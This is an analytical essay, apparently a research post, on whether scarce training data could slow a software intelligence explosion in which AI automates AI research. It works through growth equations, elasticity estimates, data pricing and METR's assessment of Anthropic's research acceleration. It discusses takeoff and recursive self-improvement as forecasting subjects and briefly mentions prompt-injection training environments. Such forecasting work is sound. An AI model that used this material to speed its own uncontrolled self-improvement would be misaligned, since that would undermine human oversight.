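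### When 5% of the budget matters more than 5%

It would be natural to conclude that an input costing 5% as much as compute can't hold up progress for long. Prices don't support that conclusion. Suppose data takes 5% of a company's budget and compute takes the other 95%. D and C are the amounts of data and compute relative to today's, and the company's output is

Output = (0.05 × D^−k + 0.95 × C^−k)^(−1/k)

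A larger k means compute is a worse substitute for data. Today both D and C are 1, so output is 1 whatever k is. If each input's price matches what its last unit adds, data's share of the budget is also 5% for every k, so the accounts of four companies with very different values of k would look the same. The table shows what happens if each of them loses half its data.

| k | Fall in output | Extra compute needed to restore output |
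|---|---|---|
| −1 (perfect substitutes) | 2.5% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 4 | 13% | 48% |
| 9 | 31% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, unlimited compute would raise output only from 69.5% to 69.7% of its old level. These values of k are made up, and nobody can work out the true value from a single year's budget.

Data's share of the budget can also change quickly. If k is 4, losing half the data makes the last unit of data 32 times as valuable relative to compute. If prices reflect this, data's share rises from 5% to 46%. A small share may therefore mean either that an input is unimportant or that it is currently plentiful.

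Ordinary web text is an extreme case, since anyone can download Common Crawl for free, but developers could not train a language model without text. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, point out that AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games of Go, used more compute than the language model GPT-3 but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code. They attribute this difference mainly to the training data.

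Budgets over several years would be more informative. If chips became cheaper relative to expert work and could easily replace it, companies would buy more chips and the experts' share of spending would fall, but if compute were a poor substitute, that share would rise. To see which was happening, a forecaster would need consistent figures for spending on data and a way to separate changes in price from changes in quality.

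### Paying for tasks that teach nothing

Even with those figures, an average price wouldn't show how much the next purchase adds. A company might pay $1,000 each for 10,000 tasks, or $10 million in total, and get nearly all of the benefit from the first 2,000.

The data may also be bad. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item was only 1.5 to 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding, but the buyer's accounts would still have recorded 5 million yuan of data.

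Chinese developers have responded by running ablations on each supplier's data, training a model with and without it and comparing the results. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that they have also begun to calculate the return on their purchases and to blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. An ablation measures how much the data improves the model, which the price doesn't show. With a few more training runs, a company could work out the compute-equivalent gain of each purchase.

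Prices will also shift as AI systems write more of the tasks. Suppose a company buys 10,000 tasks from people at $1,000 each. A year later, AI writes the easier 9,000 for $1 each, and people write the hardest 1,000 for $5,000 each. The average price has fallen by half, to about $500, but each task that people still write costs five times as much. A forecaster who followed only the average would overestimate how fast the need for experts was disappearing.

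Cheaply produced tasks aren't always usable. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many people use AI to produce buggy copies of websites, which has led to a large number of useless environments. Another worried about contractors who secretly have language models do their work.

### Experts who can't be ordered in bulk

Much of the money for data pays for people's time. Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from AI model developers. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. By October, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026).

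Besiroglu and colleagues consider experts' unwritten knowledge the main bottleneck. They argue that occasional contract work won't capture it, and that specialists will have to spend months building environments full-time. The argument again concerns Mechanize's own line of business, but at least one other supplier, Handshake AI, also employs experts full-time, about 800 of them according to Huxiu.

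Suppliers disagree about what is in short supply. Peter McIntyre, whose company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to build some of its environments, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world". A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Both could be right, since leading specialists in AI security are much rarer than, say, lawyers. A shortage of managers should be easier to fix with money than a shortage of top specialists, though perhaps not quickly, since McIntyre warns that companies which try to expand too fast will "just produce slop".

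At $400 an hour, a billion dollars buys 2.5 million hours, or a year's work from 1,250 people. The legal profession could supply that many. But if a field had only 50 leading specialists, each working 2,000 hours a year, AI companies could hire all of them for $40 million. Doubling their pay would raise the bill to $80 million without adding any hours, and that would still be less than half a percent of a $20 billion compute budget.

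## Whether automated AI research could supply its own training data

An AI company can't double the number of leading specialists in a field by doubling their pay, but it already employs specialists who can produce data about AI research. It also owns their code, the records of their experiments and the models that increasingly help them. If AI systems took over most of the research, they might also write the demonstrations, tests and training environments that their successors learn from. A software intelligence explosion would then need little data from outside the company.

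Tom Davidson makes the fullest case for this in his essay for Forethought. He expects companies to keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion would follow, and AI would learn most other jobs only after that. The explosion would start at "AI-human parity", when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, if those researchers used no AI from after 2020. Davidson guesses that AI and people together would then get perhaps ten times as much done as the people alone, because their strengths differ.

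Davidson is cautious about the first phase, up to parity, and much more confident about what comes after. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few records of good research judgement, and what they learn through reinforcement learning still transfers rather poorly to new kinds of work. If that doesn't change, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research, which he thinks could delay parity significantly.

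### Making do with the data a company has

Software progress means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, and forecasts of an explosion extend that trend. Davidson concludes that the explosion doesn't depend on a growing amount of data. For example, if a new algorithm gets the same result from half the text, a company can train a better model by using all of its text, much as if it had twice as much. The research also takes more and more experiments, but they can all use the same data.

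A more efficient algorithm doesn't help with a skill that the data leaves out. For such skills, Davidson relies on the company's complete access to the work it wants AI to learn. Suppose a model is bad at finding out why a training run failed. The company can watch it try on real failures, see where it goes wrong and have other copies of the model produce the missing training material. Given a lot of time to think, those copies could write better demonstrations than the model normally produces. They could also write tests and detailed grading rules, or build an environment full of broken training runs. Human researchers could help with all of this until fairly late in the explosion.

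The argument from efficiency works well for the quantity of data but less well for its quality. Davidson accepts that better data may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and companies have improved their data mostly by collecting good human work and discarding the rest. Anyone who extends the trend in a forecast assumes that this improvement will continue. Davidson therefore accepts two ways data would slow the explosion.

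### Better than the best human work

Davidson's "human-quality ceiling" is roughly the quality of the best data that companies can easily get from human experts, or from things that experts have built. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling. Expert demonstrations come close to it, such as the financial models that OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build for training. Environments in which a model has to rebuild complex existing software also come close. Once models are better than the experts, companies have no better data to collect, so AI has to make data better than any it has trained on.

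One method is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, train its successor to reach the same answer quickly, and then have the successor think for a long time about harder problems. This thinking takes compute, and in a software intelligence explosion it has to share a limited stock of chips with the research experiments.

When a program can score the result, AI can already produce better solutions than experts would demonstrate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Mythos Preview's solutions would therefore be better training examples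 than most experts could record in a working day, and a program could identify them using only a timer and the correctness checks.

But AI research also includes decisions that can't be scored with a timer, such as which problem to work on. Baig and colleagues tested models as judges of research proposals, and only one did measurably better than guessing. A model might write a better proposal than any person could but be unable to reliably pick it out from its other attempts.

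### Techniques without textbooks

The second slowdown, which Davidson calls the "paradigm tax", comes from AI's own discoveries. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. Davidson expects that AI at parity with people will still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and that its skill at AI research will depend heavily on such human writing. Once AI invents a technique as important as the Transformer, or a better programming language, much of that writing will no longer be relevant. AI that had caught up with people on the old techniques might then fall behind them again on the new ones.

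To teach the next model a technique it invented, an AI would have to produce a large, varied collection of documents showing the technique in use. Adding a few papers to the training text wouldn't be enough, because they can't replace millions of documents, and repeating or paraphrasing them would soon stop helping. Part of the collection would require new experiments, since nobody can explain how a method fails in large training runs until someone has tried it in one. A company could avoid this work by staying with familiar techniques, but it would miss some of the best new ones.

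Davidson sees several remedies, including better synthetic data, algorithms that need fewer examples, and models that learn more from what they read while working. Claude provides some practical support for the last of these. It already does useful work in Anthropic's private codebase, which presumably contains many unpublished methods, although Anthropic may also train it on internal material. Once a model can master a new technique from as little material as a good researcher needs, it will no longer need extra data to keep up.

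### How much slower?

Davidson would be surprised if the two slowdowns together made the explosion take more than twice as long. A rough calculation shows what this requires. Suppose data supplies a share s of software progress, measured in logarithms, and gains from data then fall to a fraction f of their old pace while everything else continues as before. The same amount of progress takes

1 / (1 − s(1 − f))

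times as long. The table gives the result for several values.

| Data's share of software progress | Data gains at half their old pace | At a quarter | No further data gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times as long | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| One half | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

If data supplies half of software progress or less, Davidson's limit holds even if data never improves again. If data supplies two thirds, as experiments with small models suggest, data has to keep improving at a quarter of its old pace or faster. That seems achievable in programming, where tests can pick out superhuman work, and much less certain for research judgement. (The formula leaves out the feedback from better AI to faster research, which determines whether a slowdown could stop the acceleration altogether.)

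### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI first has to master the process of researching new models. He lists skills that each take real experience to learn, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Even an algorithm that could learn a skill from one example would need that example. Much of what people know about this work is only in their heads, and some of the knowledge needed depends on studies that nobody has run yet.

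Reed and Davidson's disagreement is partly about timing. AI would need most of the skills on Reed's list to reach parity, and Davidson agrees that data could delay parity. But Reed also expects that even a very good automated researcher will be comparatively bad at inventing new paradigms. Davidson's plan depends on such inventions after parity, including some way for AI to learn from much less data.

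A company's own records can capture some unwritten skills. Anthropic took 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had pursued a wrong lead, for example while investigating why a training run kept crashing. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favored Anthropic's best model of November 2025 over the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

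Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. But the test does show how a company can get data on judgement without asking an expert to explain it, because the rest of the session reveals which choice was better. Anthropic used these moments as a test, but a company could also train on moments like them. The method only works once the outcome is known, so it can teach a model to debug a training run long before it can teach one to decide whether a two-year research programme is worth starting. Reed's point about studies that nobody has run still applies to such decisions.

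Peter McIntyre's objection is about how fast anyone can build good environments. Some of his company's environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. He says a shortage of experts in such attacks severely limits this work. Epoch AI also considers creating tasks and environments a key bottleneck.

Training data may be easier to supply for AI research than for cyberattacks. The experts already work for the AI companies, and they would have more time to write and check training environments as AI took over their usual work. AI can also help build the environments, as Gemini did for Apple's researchers, but nobody has shown that a leading model can build AI research environments good enough to improve a leading model.

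### Testing data choices automatically

Ryan Greenblatt points out that AI researchers could have found many past improvements in pre-training text by running ablations on different collections. This work takes a lot of patience but little insight, so automated researchers might do it much faster than people have.

The number of tests automated researchers could run depends on the size of each test. One per cent of the compute in a training run of 10^26 FLOP is enough for 100,000 tests of 10^19 FLOP each, but only 100 tests of 10^22. Small tests can mislead, because the best way to filter web pages changes with the compute budget and the task. Faster testing might also exhaust the gains from searching Common Crawl sooner.

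DatologyAI's *DataSmith* (2026) describes a system of agents that propose changes to a training dataset, make them, and test them by training models. This is direct evidence that AI can now do data research from start to finish, though DatologyAI sells data curation and so benefits from the claim. The agents also use curation tools that the company had already developed.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents researched how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the score of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The problem matters for data above the human-quality ceiling, where people would be the weaker supervisors.

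The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Both limits would apply to automated tests of training data. An agent can quickly improve a score that someone has defined, but its changes may improve the wrong thing or help only small models.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI raises the possibility that better training environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion. His main doubt about an explosion is that many algorithmic improvements deliver their gains only as training compute grows. Improvements in data may depend less on that growth. If so, they would be the part of software progress best able to continue on a fixed stock of chips, and they are also the part that worries Davidson most.

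Ho doesn't know how far this could go, and he notes that the value of better data might also depend on scale, as the value of more apps did in Apple's experiments. He leans against a dramatic acceleration, and gives a roughly 15% chance that software will become 100,000 times as efficient in one year.

### What Anthropic's acceleration shows

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at a company that uses AI heavily in its own research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

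METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The estimate relies partly on an index of scores from many tests. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast if METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

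The index rises equally whether a model improves through a better algorithm, an environment that Claude built or one that the company bought. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but this doesn't separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. METR did see separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

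Anthropic reportedly discussed its billion-dollar spending on environments for a year that almost exactly matches the period of the acceleration. If the company went ahead, the human-built environments it bought may have contributed to the faster progress, even if AI contributed more.

Two attempts to explain the acceleration leave this out. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. She estimates that software has to improve two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast, because training compute supplies the rest of the progress and has not sped up. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or fourfold to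 ninefold. She settles on about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of twelvefold.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less of the acceleration to AI. When a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. After he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs tripled, progress would triple, but labour would account for only 55% of the increase in logarithmic terms.

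Neither calculation has a separate term for data, so any gain from bought environments is counted as a gain from labour or compute. Suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as before. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and compute are equally important, labour must have become 6.25 times as productive. If better bought data accounts for a factor of 1.25, the remaining factor of 2 requires only a fourfold gain in labour productivity.

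Davidson also expects a tenfold gain at parity, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have reached parity yet. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI mainly helps human researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. People still supply much of the judgement and some of the data. The acceleration therefore belongs to Davidson's first phase, and neither of his slowdowns has had its full effect.

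It does give him some support on the human-quality ceiling. He argues that if data in some areas is already close to the ceiling and progress there hasn't slowed, passing the ceiling probably makes little difference. Programming is such an area, and progress on well-specified tasks has sped up. But faster research could hide a slowdown caused by data. Also, as Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Those are the tasks for which AI can most easily check its own training data.

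METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR examined the supply of data.

### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI leads a task on Anthropic's scale when it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise. Claude did not do any type of work entirely on its own.

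Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it. A model from the same family may be too generous or too strict, but a steady bias would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in the share of work Claude leads.

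The 26% covers all research and development together, so Claude could be leading most of the data work or almost none of it. The figure also measures who does the work, not how much the work improves the next model.

The survey is more useful as a test of Davidson's claim that a company can observe its own research. Anthropic evidently could list in considerable detail what its researchers do. If it wanted 100 training tasks for each of the 378 detailed categories, it would need 37,800 tasks. At $2,000 each, the upper end of the usual price, they would cost $76 million. Even at $20,000 each, the price of an especially complex software task, they would cost $756 million, less than the environment budget that Anthropic had reportedly discussed. Finding a reliable way to score them would be harder. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals, and an environment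 that teaches this needs a way to tell good goals from bad ones.

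## Models of self-improvement with data as a second input

Most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion are based on one short equation, in which research effort produces better software and better software produces more research effort. The equation usually has no term for data. Adding one can change the forecast slightly or completely, depending on how fast the supply of useful data grows as AI improves and whether more research effort can make up for a shortage.

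### The one-input equation

Let S be software efficiency, which doubles when a given capability needs half as much training compute, and let E be research effort. The usual equation is

growth rate of S = c × E^m × S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent m sets how much extra effort speeds up progress, and b sets how quickly further progress gets harder. If b is 1, for example, doubling S halves its growth rate unless effort rises too.

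If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, forecasters usually assume that E is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m−b), so progress accelerates if m is larger than b, that is, if r = m/b is above 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate how fast this could go. They use m = 1.40 and b = 1.01, the averages for three fields of AI research, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of S takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and the equation gives infinite progress about two months later. Chan and colleagues accept that this can't happen, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited.

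The speed of the acceleration depends on m − b as well as on r. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.4 but lengthens the 17 months to 32. An m of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The exponents come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable.

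The link between S and E is uncertain too. A company whose models become cheaper to run can run more copies of them. But the estimates of r measure training efficiency, and more efficient training mostly gives smarter AI researchers rather than more of them. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth.

### Estimates of r

When S grows at a steady rate, the benefit of rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, and r equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of effort. Ho and Whitfill used two measures of effort, the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and a combination of OpenAI's compute and staff numbers.

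Two other models use their own values. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, takes its default value from an earlier study of software by Erdil and colleagues. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year.

| Estimate | r |
|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, papers in three fields | 1.2 to 1.9 |
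| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's compute and staff | about 0.96 |
| The same, with compute held fixed | about 0.32 |
| GATE, default value | 1.25 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 |

The range of 1.2 to 1.9 covers only the central estimates. The 90% intervals are 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. Counting papers also misses work in one field that contributes to another, such as the ideas from computer vision that helped make the Transformer possible.

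The drop to 0.32 comes from treating compute as a separate input to research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort. If it stops growing while AI labour keeps multiplying, only the remaining third grows, and r falls to a third of its value. The same correction would lower all three estimates based on papers to below 1.

Other corrections would raise r. Most of these estimates assume that software efficiency triples each year. Ho argues in his review for Epoch AI that it now grows about tenfold a year, and that correcting this should raise r several-fold, but in the steady-growth formula the correction would only roughly double r, since the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.1 times that of 3. Effort may also be growing faster than before, which would lower r. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute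 running coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns may be high enough for software to grow ever faster, but that the evidence isn't conclusive. That still seems right. The examples below use r = 1.2, a value at which even a modest drag from data can keep growth from accelerating.

### Adding data

Let Q be the amount of useful data, counting its quality and coverage as well as its quantity. Effort and data together produce a combined research input F, which doubles if both of them double:

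growth rate of S = c × F(E, Q)^m × S^(−b)

If only one input grows, the effect on F depends on how well that input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on F. If σ is above 1, enough of either input can eventually make up for a lack of the other. If σ is exactly 1, the formula is called Cobb–Douglas, and F has no ceiling but rises more slowly when only one input grows than when both do. The three cases that follow are an illustration, not a published model, and they describe long-run growth.

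Suppose first that effort can't replace data (σ is below 1), and that useful data comes from people and the outside world at a steady growth rate g. Effort soon outgrows data, so F grows only as fast as Q. The growth of S then settles at

growth rate of S = m × g / b = r × g

If useful data doubles every 12 months and r is 1.2, software ends up doubling every 10 months. This is rapid progress, but it doesn't accelerate, however many AI researchers the company runs. (With r below 1, effort would be the scarce input and growth would fade away.)

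Now suppose that AI makes the data, and that Q grows in proportion to S^h. At h = 1, data keeps pace with software. At h = 0.8, each doubling of S brings only 1.74 times as much useful data. If effort still can't replace data, F follows whichever of the two grows more slowly, and progress accelerates only if

r × (the smaller of 1 and h) > 1

If effort can partly replace data, the condition is easier to meet. With Cobb–Douglas and equal weights, F is the square root of E × Q, which grows in proportion to S^((1+h)/2). Acceleration then requires

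r × (1 + h) / 2 > 1

The table compares these results for r = 1.2 and h = 0.8. The last column also assumes that b is 1.

| Role of data | Value that must exceed 1 | Length of the eleventh doubling, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the equation | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| AI makes it, and effort can partly replace it | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| AI makes it, and effort can't replace it | 0.96 | 1.32 |

The same r and h can give either acceleration or a slowdown, depending only on whether effort can replace data. The higher r is, the lower h must be for irreplaceable data to prevent acceleration. At r = 1.9, h must be below 0.53.

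There seems to be no published estimate of h, but it is probably higher for programming than for research judgement. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion might be possible even if most software progress comes from data, because AI could improve the data itself, which corresponds to a high h.

Better algorithms can also raise h, because they get more out of the same data. Cunningham and colleagues mention a similar argument, based on a 2024 finding by Ho and others that most algorithmic progress comes from using data more efficiently. Ho now calls his evidence weak, because small changes to the fitting procedure can shift most of the estimated gain to parameters. The argument also applies mainly to the quantity of data, not its coverage.

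### Does a handicap stop the acceleration?

Davidson claims data problems will delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it from accelerating. He thinks losing human data would make every later step harder by roughly the same factor. In a footnote to his essay for Forethought, he gives an example in which AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With a bottleneck, the two steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

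Without any handicap, the steps in the table take 10, 8 and 6.4 months, each 80% as long as the one before.

| Handicap | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 8 | 6.4 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 15 | 12 | 9.6 |
| None at first, then 30% more with each step | 10 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| Every step takes 3 months more | 13 | 11 | 9.4 |

If every step takes 1.5 times as long, each step still takes 80% as long as the last, and only the constant c in the equation is smaller. Davidson's conclusion therefore follows from his premise. But if that factor grows by 30% with each step, the steps get longer. The break-even point is 25%, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, it would be about 31% per doubling of S.

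An h below 1 produces this kind of growing handicap. With m = 1.2, b = 1 and irreplaceable data, an h of 0.8 makes the handicap grow by 18% per doubling. Acceleration can continue only if that growth is at most 15%.

Davidson expects an equal handicap because, once AI has passed the best human work, neither the next step nor the one after it can draw on better human data. Both steps lack the same help, but lacking it could slow one more than the other. Checking research ideas could take a growing share of the work as the ideas move further beyond what anyone understands, or a shrinking share if models learn to manage with fewer examples. Davidson offers no measurement either way, so an equal handicap is only a reasonable starting assumption.

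Davidson also describes a version in which passing the human ceiling helps. If data has been getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches the best human work, past software progress already includes a growing drag, and estimates of r based on that progress are too low. If the drag stops growing above the ceiling, progress accelerates more than those estimates suggest. Davidson leans against this version because he sees a fairly sharp difference between extracting existing expertise and creating it from scratch.

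If he is right about the sharp difference, progress could slow before it speeds up again. Suppose the handicap of 1.5 begins at the second step. The steps then take 10, 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, and after the second step an observer could easily and mistakenly conclude that the explosion had failed.

In the last row of the table, the handicap is a fixed number of months per step instead of a fixed proportion. Progress accelerates at first, but no step can take less than three months. Waiting for experts to finish a new set of tasks, or for a real-world trial to end, would have this effect. So would training, since Chan and colleagues note that a large run can take three months or more. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a central role to the time each pass through the feedback loop takes. He finds that growth towards infinity in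 finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

### How soon a shortage would matter

Even if data sets a ceiling on the speed of software progress, that ceiling may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example for compute in which the elasticity of substitution is 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast.

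The same formula can describe data. If data has weight w in F and stays fixed while effort grows without limit, F can rise by at most a factor of w^(−σ/(1−σ)). If the company divides its spending optimally, w equals data's share of the initial research budget.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum rise in F if data has a weight of 50% | If data has a weight of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 3.2 million-fold |
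| 0.67 | 4-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold | 2.1-fold |

Research effort could increase greatly in a short time. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. With an elasticity of 0.83 and a weight of 5%, research could speed up greatly before a shortage of data stopped the acceleration. The shortage would stop it almost at once if the elasticity were 0.2.

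The available measurements don't settle which row is realistic. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity between research labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could largely replace compute.

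But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and each of those became more expensive as the models grew. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

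They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. According to a later Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

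*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) compares compute and data in a much narrower setting. It estimates how well extra training steps can replace labelled images when a company adapts a computer vision model to one task. The elasticity of substitution was 0.98 when the model had to distinguish two classes of image, 0.79 with 50 classes and 0.67 with 1,000. The fitted formula only allows values between 0 and 1, so the estimates could not have shown that training steps and images replace each other easily. The downward trend is more informative. If it extends beyond image classification, data would be harder to replace in far more complex tasks such as AI research.

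### Data in published takeoff models

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) argues that economists should treat data as a separate input because it costs money to acquire, becomes outdated and is worth more in some combinations than in others. It does not specify the form of the equation or the elasticity. Most models of AI takeoff have not treated data as a separate input.

| Model | What drives software progress | Treatment of data |
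|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Research labour | Left out for simplicity |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers, or labour and compute | Left out, as they acknowledge in a footnote |
| Whitfill and Wu | Labour and research compute | Left out |
| GATE | Spending on software research | No separate term in the software equation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Labour, compute and AI capabilities | A separate input to AI capabilities |

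Chan and colleagues discuss data as a possible bottleneck. They expect it to matter less for AI research, where agents can quickly test their own changes, than for fields such as biology. They don't include this judgement in their calculation of a tenfold acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues come closest to a model with two inputs. In their model, better AI raises a company's revenue, the revenue pays for more data, and the data makes the next AI better. The strength of this loop is the product of the effects at each step. If a 1% rise in capabilities raises revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more data raises capabilities by 0.2%, the loop contributes 0.1. The total across all loops must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without outside help, so the loops through algorithms and compute would have to supply the rest.

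The model assumes the flow of new data rises in proportion to revenue. This seems optimistic for the scarcest kinds of data, such as work by a field's few leading specialists. But the model doesn't directly include AI making its own training data, which could be the more important source in a software intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A lack of data on other kinds of work could hold back broad capabilities while the research loop continued to accelerate, which a model with a single measure of capability can't represent.

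When they put numbers into their model, they leave out the loops through revenue, for simplicity and because they expect those loops to be slower. The condition for acceleration in this simplified version has no term for data, and they note that hardly any estimates exist of what AI companies spend on data. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, makes research at least 15% more productive. The best available figures imply a gain of about 9% per point between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, though that gain has probably been rising. The 15% threshold depends on how strongly better algorithms raise capabilities. If a shortage of data weakened that effect by a quarter, the threshold would rise to about 20%.

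Leaving data out of the historical record may have little effect on the estimate of r. Suppose data makes up 10% of research spending and has grown fivefold a year, while everything else has grown threefold. Counting data would then lower an r of 1 only to about 0.96. But that calculation covers years in which companies kept buying more data. If the supply of data then stopped growing and effort couldn't replace it, software progress would eventually fade to nothing, even if the estimate of r had been nearly right.
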